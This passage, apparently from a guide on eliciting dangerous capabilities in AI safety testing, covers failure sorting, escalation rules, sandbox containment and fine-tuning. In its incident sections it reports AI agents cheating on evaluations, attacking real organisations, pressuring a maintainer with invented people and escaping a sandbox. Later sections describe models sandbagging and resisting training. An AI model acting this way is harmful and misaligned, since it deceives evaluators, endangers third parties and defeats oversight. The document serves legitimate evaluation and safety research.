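Testers can't try every possible prompt, so the plan needs a list of changes to try and a rule for when to stop. The list might include asking for written reasoning, breaking the task into parts, explaining the tools, and stating how much of the token budget is left. The rule might let testers stop after five changes in a row each fail to add 0.05 to the score on the development tasks. Testers can also have a language model rewrite the prompts, which makes hundreds of variants easy to produce but increases the risk of accidentally fitting the prompt to the development tasks. AISI asks researchers to report both the changes that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the ones that failed.

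A model may use a supplied tool badly, so testers should check the transcripts to confirm that it called the tool, that the call worked and that it used the output. A common fault on METR's list is fetching web pages through the command line when the agent has a proper browser. One sentence in the prompt may correct this.

Separate held-out tasks prevent one kind of leakage, but the model can still find the answers itself, and each added tool makes this more likely. A model with internet access may search for published solutions, and one that can read files may find an answer left in the test environment. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success of this kind is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real attack, where there is no answer file to find, so testers need to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

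### How METR sorts failures

METR's 2024 guidelines are more specific about which failures testers should fix, and when. They begin with a minimum set-up, which includes a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and see the results, and handle tasks too long for its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, testers use the one that performs best. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning, partly because it can remove refusals.

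The testers then sort every failed run by its cause. A *spurious failure* has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off half of the instructions. A *real failure* has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A *tradeoff* is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on the next.

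On the development tasks, testers fix the spurious failures and make an honest attempt to fix the real ones by training the model or improving the scaffold. On the held-out tasks, they still deal with every spurious failure, either by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, repairing the problem mid-run, or counting the run as a success. They leave the real failures alone, because fixing those during the scored run would fit the set-up to the test.

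METR lets testers treat tradeoffs like spurious failures and fix them even in the scored run. Alternatively, testers can fix at least the five most important types of tradeoff on the development tasks, then treat any that remain in the scored run as real failures.

It can be hard to tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. METR treats a habit as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, a language model could learn to spot it reliably, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious problem, but one that underestimates some tasks and overestimates others probably has a real one.

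METR lets testers stop improving the set-up once they have fixed or patched all spurious failures on the development tasks and have addressed either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. A real failure counts as addressed if the testers tried to fix it and did not succeed.

Testers can check the result in several ways. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the held-out ones suggests overfitting. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the total falls noticeably after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR regards this as evidence of gaming, since repairs ought to raise a score. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known, or on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers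 can't recover the hidden ability, their elicitation is too weak.

METR had not confirmed by experiment that its three categories are natural groups or that the failures in each behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The distinction between a bug and a limit of the model is still useful, but the number five is not based on any measurement. Two careful testers could also sort the same run differently, though an outsider with the transcripts can check their sorting.

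### An escalation rule worked on 40 failed runs

METR's rule sets when testers stop working on one set-up. A ladder also needs a rule for whether they then move up, and the same sorted failures can help decide this.

Suppose the testers have a rung with written reasoning, a command line and a basic browser. They run 20 development tasks three times each, and the threshold is 0.50. The model succeeds in 20 of the 60 runs, a score of 0.33. The testers sort the 40 failures, fix the spurious ones and repeat those runs, with these invented results:

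| Cause of failure | Category | Failed runs at first | Failed runs after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the task | Spurious | 6 | 0 |
| Scaffold cut off the instructions | Spurious | 5 | 0 |
| Submitted an unchecked answer with budget left | Spurious | 3 | 0 |
| Checked every step and ran out of tokens | Tradeoff | 5 | 5 |
| Browser misread particular sites | Tradeoff | 3 | 3 |
| Lost information from early in the task | Real | 7 | 11 |
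| Misunderstood a technical concept | Real | 5 | 8 |
| Lost sight of the goal | Real | 4 | 6 |
| Misjudged the tokens an approach would need | Real | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 40 | 35 |

The testers stay on this rung until they fix the causes of the 14 spurious failures, because a score that includes those failures can't support any conclusion. After the fixes, 5 of the 14 runs succeed and 9 fail for real reasons, which brings the score to 25 out of 60, or 0.42. If the testers had instead counted all 14 as successes, the score would have been 0.57, above the threshold. That shortcut saves time if the developer is willing to add the safeguards anyway, but a developer hoping to show that the model is below the threshold has to make the repairs.

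METR doesn't specify how many failures make a type "major", so the plan should. If the threshold is at least three failures, five major types remain in the table. If the testers try to fix all five with the methods allowed on this rung and make no progress, they have met METR's condition and can stop improving this set-up.

The next rung adds a better browser and a scaffold that keeps notes and summarises earlier work. These could help with the 11 runs in which the model lost information, the 6 in which it lost track of the goal and the 3 with browser errors. If all 20 became successes, the score would be 45 out of 60, or 0.75. This is above the threshold, so the testers must move up. They would have to do so even if only 5 in 14 repaired runs succeeded, as before, since the 20 runs would then yield about 7 more successes and a score of 0.53.

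Testers can also use the counts to choose which rung to try. If 26 of the 35 remaining failures had come from misunderstood concepts and only 3 from lost information or the browser, the better scaffold could have raised the score to at most 28 out of 60, or 0.47. The testers could then skip it and go to a rung with fine-tuning or expert help, which might supply the missing knowledge. If runs end because they run out of tokens, that suggests trying a larger budget instead.

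If the successes plus all the failures that any remaining rung might fix total less than the threshold, the testers have no reason, based on these counts, to try another rung. They can go on to the held-out tasks, where they use the safety margin to decide whether they may give an all-clear.

On a ladder, METR's two ways of stopping should lead to different next steps. Testers who have dealt with every major type of failure have a fairly good idea of what the set-up can do. If they stop after the first five types to save time, while new ones are still appearing, further repairs might have raised the score. In that case the result should count as inconclusive and the testers should move up a rung, unless the score is so low that the safety margin covers any such increase.

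Someone who wants a low result could claim after the fact that no higher rung would help. The plan should therefore list in advance which causes of failure each rung might fix, and count any unlisted cause as fixable. This will sometimes send testers to a higher rung unnecessarily, since a run stopped by a browser error on its third step might have failed later even without the error.

### How much prompts and scaffolds add

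The 2024 buffer-overflow exercises showed very large gains, but the models were weak by today's standards. A June 2026 case study suggests that simple methods still matter a great deal, even with stronger models.

The tasks required an agent to work out which poems a hidden judge preferred. The agent wrote a prompt for a second model, which produced poems for the judge to score. The agent could obtain at most 100 to 10,000 scores, depending on the experiment, and its result depended on how well its final prompt did. In most of the experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was both agent and judge, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. The researchers used five judges with different preferences.

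The most effective prompt told the agent that the task could be learned and that near-perfect results were possible. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 scores, adding this information raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412. The agents improved by making better use of their scores, not by obtaining more of them.

The best scaffolds kept the agent's context short. In one, whenever an agent submitted its answer, a fresh agent took over with a summary and all the earlier files. Another compressed the context every 40,000 tokens. Combining the fresh-agent method with the prompt roughly doubled the result at every budget.

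Other scaffolds added little. One replied to every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, the agent eventually wrote that it had no useful ideas left and stopped requesting scores, with more than half of the budget unused on average. Another scaffold prevented the agent from finishing until it had used 95% of its budget. Agents reached that target by rescoring old prompts in large batches, which had little benefit. Using a manager agent with several subordinates did not help either, nor did a long prompt urging the agent to try hard.

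A more complicated scaffold is not necessarily a higher rung on the ladder. A plan could require at least two scaffolds of different designs, one of which manages context, and use the best result.

The doubling comes from one family of harmless tasks, so it can't serve as a general estimate of the elicitation gap. Some of it may also come from extra compute. With a budget of 1,000 scores, the scaffolds that shortened the context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the same prompt without them. Testers who compare scaffolds should record how many tokens each one uses, or they may credit the design with a gain that more tokens alone would have produced.

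Even so, the result is a reason not to stop early. If a model scores 0.25 with a plain set-up and the threshold is 0.50, doubling its score would bring it to the threshold. Testers who have not tried such methods have little basis for concluding from the lower score that the model cannot reach the threshold.

The successful prompt told the agent that the task could be solved, which the researchers knew to be true. In a test of a dangerous capability, however, a tester may tell an agent to persist with a task that a configuration error has made impossible. If the agent has internet access, it may then look for a solution outside the test.

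### When agents reached real systems

Something like this happened at AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers set seven models to work on two simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The testers counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

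In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

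Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, the other nine runs were presumably Mythos 5's, out of 43. That is about a fifth, but it isn't a reliable rate for the model, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. This was leakage as well as a security failure, because an attempt that builds on an earlier one no longer measures what the model can do alone.

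AISI gave several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In METR's terms the error was a bug in the task, and a pilot that checked the intended solution might have caught it. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed. The prompt did not forbid this use of the internet, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reviewed that decision quickly enough.

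OpenAI's models got out by other routes. In July, they escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, through a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes a separate case at Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website, and OpenAI says the model thought the site was part of the simulation. The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse, since it gave the model a reason to treat everything it could reach as a legitimate target.

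Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked outside systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that all the incidents took place in outside testers' environments. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic and AISI paused some of their cyber tests and changed how they run them. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to more isolated environments and added a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts staff. It now requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor runs continuously and establish whether each task is possible. Before a test, the testers must have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision.

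AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

### Verifying containment before widening access

A ladder should treat each increase in access as a new rung with a safety condition. Before giving an agent a tool with wider reach than its current ones, testers must verify that the environment will contain it. If they cannot, they do not move up, even if the escalation rule would otherwise require it.

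In a follow-up on the causes of its incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Better-behaved models will not remove this need, because testers deliberately switch off filters and weaken refusals to measure what a model can do. Doing so removes some of the protections that would otherwise restrain the model.

To verify the sandbox, testers should list every system the agent may contact, then try to connect to others from inside the sandbox and confirm that those attempts fail. They should also stage a forbidden action and check that the monitoring stops it during the run. Reading the configuration file is not enough, since the testers at Irregular mistakenly believed that internet access was off.

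The people who build a sandbox can also overlook information it reveals. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. It is therefore sensible to also have the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses, under supervision. Testers should repeat this search with every new model, which may find weaknesses the previous one missed.

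The testers must also confirm that each task can be solved within the rules, and the prompt should state what is out of bounds. These precautions make trouble less likely but don't contain the model if it occurs, so they can't replace the technical barriers.

Tighter containment can lower the score, because an agent without internet access can't download tools or look up documentation the way a real attacker can. Testers can recover part of the difference by placing copies of common tools and reference pages inside the sandbox. Anthropic's rules for outside testers exclude internet access, while AISI still allows it, under fine-grained controls, where someone has justified the need. A tester bound by Anthropic's rules has to use a wider safety margin to account for whatever an offline test misses.

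A failed containment check must never count in the model's favour. Otherwise a developer could avoid a rung by neglecting the sandbox and report the low score from the rung below. If the testers can't safely give the model the access that the threat scenario calls for, and the margin doesn't cover the difference, the result is inconclusive. The developer can repair the sandbox and continue, or treat the model as over the threshold.

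## Deciding when to fine-tune the model

Unlike the prompts, scaffolds and tools on the lower rungs, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so testers are no longer scoring the model that the developer will release. Many outside testers also lack the access that fine-tuning requires.

Training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Training on a handful of examples may do no more than a good prompt would, while training on ten thousand may supply the capability, as the dictionary would.

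How much this matters depends on the attacker. A group that holds the weights can train the model too, so any skill that training adds counts in full. A novice who only has a chat window can't train the model, so the score after training is only an upper limit on what the novice could get. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and training raises a model's score from 0.20 to 0.55. The model has reached the threshold for the group, but the result for the novice is unclear until testers know how much of the gain was new skill. If training had raised the score only to 0.30, the result would be reassuring about both attackers.

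### Four triggers

The table gives four reasons to fine-tune, each as a condition that testers can check. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own earlier tests.

| Trigger | Condition in the plan | Training required |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that prompting does not remove | After five changes of prompt, the score plus the share of attempts refused is at or above the all-clear limit | A version of the model without refusals |
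| Erratic or suspiciously low scores | The score is 0.15 or more below what related harmless tasks predict, or equivalent prompts give scores 0.15 or more apart | Supervised training on demonstrations of the tested task |
| Exposed weights | The developer plans to publish the weights, or cannot rule out theft by the attackers in the threat scenario | Every kind of training those attackers could use, whatever the score |
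| A score near the threshold | The best score is below the threshold but inside the safety margin | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning if the score is still inside the margin |

The rule on refusals assumes that the model would have succeeded every time it refused. With an all-clear limit of 0.25, a model that scores 0.18 and refuses 6 of 60 attempts could be as high as 0.28, so the testers must fine-tune it to remove the refusals. If it refuses only 2 of 60, the total is 0.21 and this rule doesn't require fine-tuning. Graders should also count partial refusals, such as a fluent answer that leaves out the dangerous step. The rule matters mostly to outside testers who received the public version, since a developer can supply a version without refusals from the start.

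Bugs and other spurious failures often cause odd scores, so testers should fix them before they apply the second rule. They should predict the model's score from its results on similar but harmless work, because its size is a poor guide. For a test on pathogens, that work might be answering questions about ordinary laboratory protocols.

If a model's weights are exposed, testers must fine-tune it even if it has failed every task so far. The rule should also cover later changes of plan. If a developer clears a model for use through an interface and decides six months later to publish the weights, the earlier clearance no longer applies, and testers must fine-tune the model before release.

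The last trigger uses the safety margin. With the allowances from the earlier example, the all-clear limit is 0.25 after testers have tried tools and 0.35 after they have also tried fine-tuning. Testers must therefore fine-tune a model that scores 0.30 with tools. If it then scores 0.33, they can clear it.

### What each kind of training can show

A version of the model that does not refuse requests shows how it responds to those it would otherwise decline. Some developers keep such a *helpful-only* version for their own tests, and others make one by further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewarded its model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, without lowering its scores on general science questions. This training removes open refusals, but it may not help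 if the model gives wrong answers instead of refusing.

In supervised training, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done correctly. This method needs few examples and directly tests whether the model can produce the right behaviour, but the result depends on who wrote the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the trained model did better than the weaker model but often remained far below its own hidden ability. They pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 in 2024 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score. Demonstrations from human experts have the same limitation once the model can do the task better than the experts.

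Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more frequent. The model can find methods that nobody thought to demonstrate, and it acquires new skills with enough training. But training can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally, so a flat score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it never tried the right approach.

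### Models that researchers trained to hide an ability

Researchers can compare these methods on models with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models that METR recommends. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models with about seven billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password.

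On tasks that required a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because the model learns little from such short answers. With good demonstrations, the models came close to their password-level performance on programming, mathematics and the exam. They fell well short on explaining the bug in a piece of code, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely.

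Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability in programming and bug explanation but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce.

A lock added by a short round of training might be unusually easy to remove, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tested very small models that they locked from the start of training. Demonstrations still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many.

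*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used a tougher lock, which changed the model's internal representations as well as its answers. The researchers compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised training. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, fine-tuning methods generally worked best. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity, failed on the tougher locks.

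In these studies, the researchers knew that their models were hiding something. AISI and its partners removed that advantage in December 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones they were. Both sandbagging models came from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and imitated the 8-billion version when they underperformed. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's "password" was a change in the indentation of the list of tools.

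At first, the auditors had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models. They judged one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and said they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the honest models. They had tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, but Cedar gained less from these than one of the honest models did. Some prompts that had nothing to do with the task raised honest models' scores as much as sensible prompts did.

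The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests and the auditors caught it, though they still judged only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to do the same with the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

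However, Oak gained only 13 points when given its password. The demonstration may have produced the remaining 22 by teaching Oak new skills or by repairing damage from the earlier training. Some of those points may also come from the procedure, because the researchers kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the evaluation. This is acceptable when looking for sandbagging, but in a scored run testers should choose the stage using separate development tasks.

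Honest models also improved after training. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and most rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. A large gain after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding something. This is less of a problem for a ladder, since testers need to know how capable the model is and can often leave open why it scored low at first.

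Neither of two less demanding kinds of training worked on both sandbaggers in the same study. Training against refusals nearly eliminated refusals, but it didn't raise either model's scores and lowered most of them. Earlier researchers had succeeded with this method, often using training data much closer to the test. Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar, which gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on one science demonstration, but Oak gained nothing on those exercises from training on other tasks.

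Oak's result fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even those with a different password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Testers don't know in advance which subjects a model is hiding, so the demonstrations should come from the kind of task that the threshold concerns. If a plan substitutes something easier or safer, testers should count the rung as only partly done.

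### When reinforcement learning fails

A model might also resist the training itself. During reinforcement learning, it could avoid the actions that would earn a high score, so that training never reinforces them. Jang and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*.

The arithmetic of a common algorithm, GRPO, makes this possible. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm gives attempt *i* an advantage of

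(*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt in the group fails, the scores are identical, there is no advantage to reward, and the model learns nothing from the task. Suppose a model lets itself succeed once in a thousand attempts and each group has eight. Then more than 99% of groups contain no success at all.

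Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to underperform in this way on biology and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning while continuing to do well on related work. Supervised training on harmless examples then quickly recovered the hidden ability. Adding random noise to the weights exposed these models, as did monitoring their reasoning or only their actions.

The researchers had trained these models to resist, so the result does not show that ordinary models would. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training, though the models were weaker at acting on that reasoning. Still, when testers suspect that a model is hiding its abilities, a low score after reinforcement learning alone is not enough to rule this out.

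The evidence for supervised training has a weakness too. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that recovering an ability proves little about the method if the model was easy to unlock. It describes new test models that better resist both prompting and training. Concealment may also keep improving, since *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that a bad actor could use its account of how sandbagging works to train models that resist discovery.

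### Whether to prompt or train first

If testers see no sign that the model is hiding an ability, they should keep the usual order and begin with prompts. If they suspect hiding, they should record the plain-prompt baseline and go straight to supervised training. In the auditing game, the auditors did worse than guessing after 160 hours without training the model, but training on one demonstration recovered the hidden ability in every case where the researchers tried it on the tested task.

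Before fine-tuning, testers can quickly try *prefill*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that prefill partly recovered a hidden ability without demonstrations or training. If the model's score rises after prefill, that is a reason to fine-tune it. Testers still have reason to continue if the score doesn't rise, because prefill recovered the ability only partly.

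Within the fine-tuning rung, supervised training should come before reinforcement learning. A few demonstrations give the model some successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even mediocre demonstrations often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps. A plan might start with one demonstration, then use sixteen, then a few hundred if the answers are short, and then move to reinforcement learning.

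This order has exceptions. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and for open-ended research there may be no perfect example to imitate. In those cases testers may have to rely on reinforcement learning with a good grader, and should keep a wider margin because of the ways this method can fail.

Deciding when to fine-tune is harder when a model gives testers no reason for suspicion. Cedar's transcripts looked innocent, and its scores resembled those of a smaller, honest model on one task after another. The trigger for odd scores would probably not have fired, because Cedar also scored low on harmless tasks. One demonstration takes so little effort that a plan could require it before clearing any model, even if no trigger has fired. Taylor and colleagues make a similar recommendation to developers.

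### Starting at the top with gpt-oss

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights knows from the outset that it must fine-tune, so it can start with fine-tuning. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled staff, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

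For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser, gave it expert and public datasets, and had another model, o3, plant errors in published laboratory protocols for it to find. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. The trained model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20% on those questions, but still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two performed about equally on average on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation.

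For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final score. The improvement was small enough to be noise. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model hadn't refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly. The researchers also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful runs and several ways of sampling more answers. None of these added more than four points.

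The supervised fine-tuning attempt is useful evidence that gpt-oss was not hiding hacking ability. If the model had been hiding it behind a lock like those in the experiments, training on successful demonstrations would probably have raised its score. However, the demonstrations came from easier exercises than the final test, so a very selective lock could have survived the training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. This result is a much stronger basis for releasing weights than a test of the public version. A safety margin is still necessary on this rung, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring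 the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Although the testers started at the top of the ladder, they could still learn what the lower steps contributed because they scored the original model, a version without refusals and the specially trained versions separately. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, so a less capable attacker could have achieved much of it. A developer that reports only the final score leaves that information out.

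OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and found that it added little to what was already available. That finding doesn't establish that the model is below a threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. The plan should therefore keep the fixed threshold even if it also uses the comparison.

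When Jang and colleagues simulated OpenAI's biology set-up with their locked models in 2026, reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden ability. The gpt-oss model did improve in biology, so it evidently wasn't resisting completely. But a developer copying OpenAI's method should include supervised training in every field, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity.

### What access an outside tester needs

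An outside tester can fine-tune the model only with the developer's cooperation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With *black-box* access, testers can send requests and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds limited views of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the tester's own data. *White-box* access opens those workings fully and includes control over the mathematical objective used in training.

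Using a version of the model without refusals counts as black-box access, because the tester only queries it. Supervised training on the tester's demonstrations requires unfiltered grey-box access, since a developer's safety filter might reject the examples that the test depends on. Reinforcement learning requires more access, because the tester's grader has to feed into the training. In practice, the developer may need to run that training.

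Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information and time to form three Access Levels. Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, which they consider the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. Level 2 adds fine-tuning and more detail about how the developer tested and deployed the model. They regard it as the current state of the art and clearly within reach of frontier companies. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and goes beyond current practice. An outside tester who may have to fine-tune should therefore ask for Level 2.

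Training through an interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A leaked training set or list of weaknesses could still help an attacker, so Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of what testers do and confidentiality agreements.

Lack of time can be as serious an obstacle as lack of permission. AISI's auditors had permission to train on the hacking exercises but no time left to do it. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Testers should therefore write their demonstrations and rehearse the training on an open-weight model before the testing period begins.

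### When the developer refuses access

If the developer refuses, the testers record the rung as not done, with the date, the reason given and the access they requested. They must not record that the model showed no improvement on it. The allowance for untried methods also stays the same. In the earlier example, the all-clear limit remains 0.25 instead of rising to 0.35, so the result for a model that scored 0.30 with tools is still inconclusive.

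Testers who don't fine-tune the model must limit their claim to what they tested. Suppose the model scored 0.22 with prompts and tools, and the only trigger for fine-tuning was the possible theft of the weights. The testers may report that the model is below the threshold for people who use it through the public interface, but they make no claim about anyone who could train it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this narrower claim is of little use because everyone could train the model, and the testers should not give an all-clear.

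If testers suspect that the model is hiding an ability, they can claim even less. A novice using the public interface might stumble on a prompt that unlocks it, so without supervised training, the result remains inconclusive for every kind of attacker.

A tester without full access can compromise by sending the demonstrations to the developer, which trains the model and returns it for black-box testing, or by examining the transcripts and methods of fine-tuning that the developer has already done. In both cases the report should name who did the training, because a developer that wants a low score could put little effort into it. Testers can check for this by including a harmless task that the model does badly and that demonstrations are known to improve. If the score on that task doesn't improve, the training was probably too weak, and the rung still counts as not done.

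Testers should request fine-tuning access while writing the plan and record the developer's answer there before the first run. If the developer grants access at the start and withdraws it after seeing a score of 0.45, it has changed the test in response to a result, and testers should say so in the report.

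## Raising the compute budget and knowing when to stop

Until recently, testers had little reason to raise the token budget far above the usual level. METR noted in 2024 that agents made little use of the extra tokens. They tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly just cost more.

This had changed for hacking tasks by March 2026, when AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* appeared. AISI gave models 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security firm Irregular gave them 1,000 turns. In each turn, the model writes something and usually calls a tool. Both used software that condensed earlier work so the model could continue past its context limit. Models released since November 2025 productively used budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the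 budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold. It also cited METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks might not benefit in the same way.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if another model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

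The five benchmarks covered advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line tasks (TerminalBench), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens, and five had attempted "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million.

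The table shows the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the researchers' limit. The last column shows that gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
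| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both seem to gain little, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget rose by only about a third, and scores were still climbing quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and scores hardly moved. The two largest gains are uncertain by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

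AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This looks larger than the gain in the table, mainly because AISI started from a smaller budget. It measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the table starts at 7.3 and 16 million, by which point the models had made most of their gains. The 25% is probably also a relative increase. AISI's matching figure for mathematics and academic questions is 22%, which in percentage points would exceed the table's whole gain on those questions, even though the table starts from an equal or smaller budget there. If so, a software score that ended at 0.66 would have started at about 0.53.

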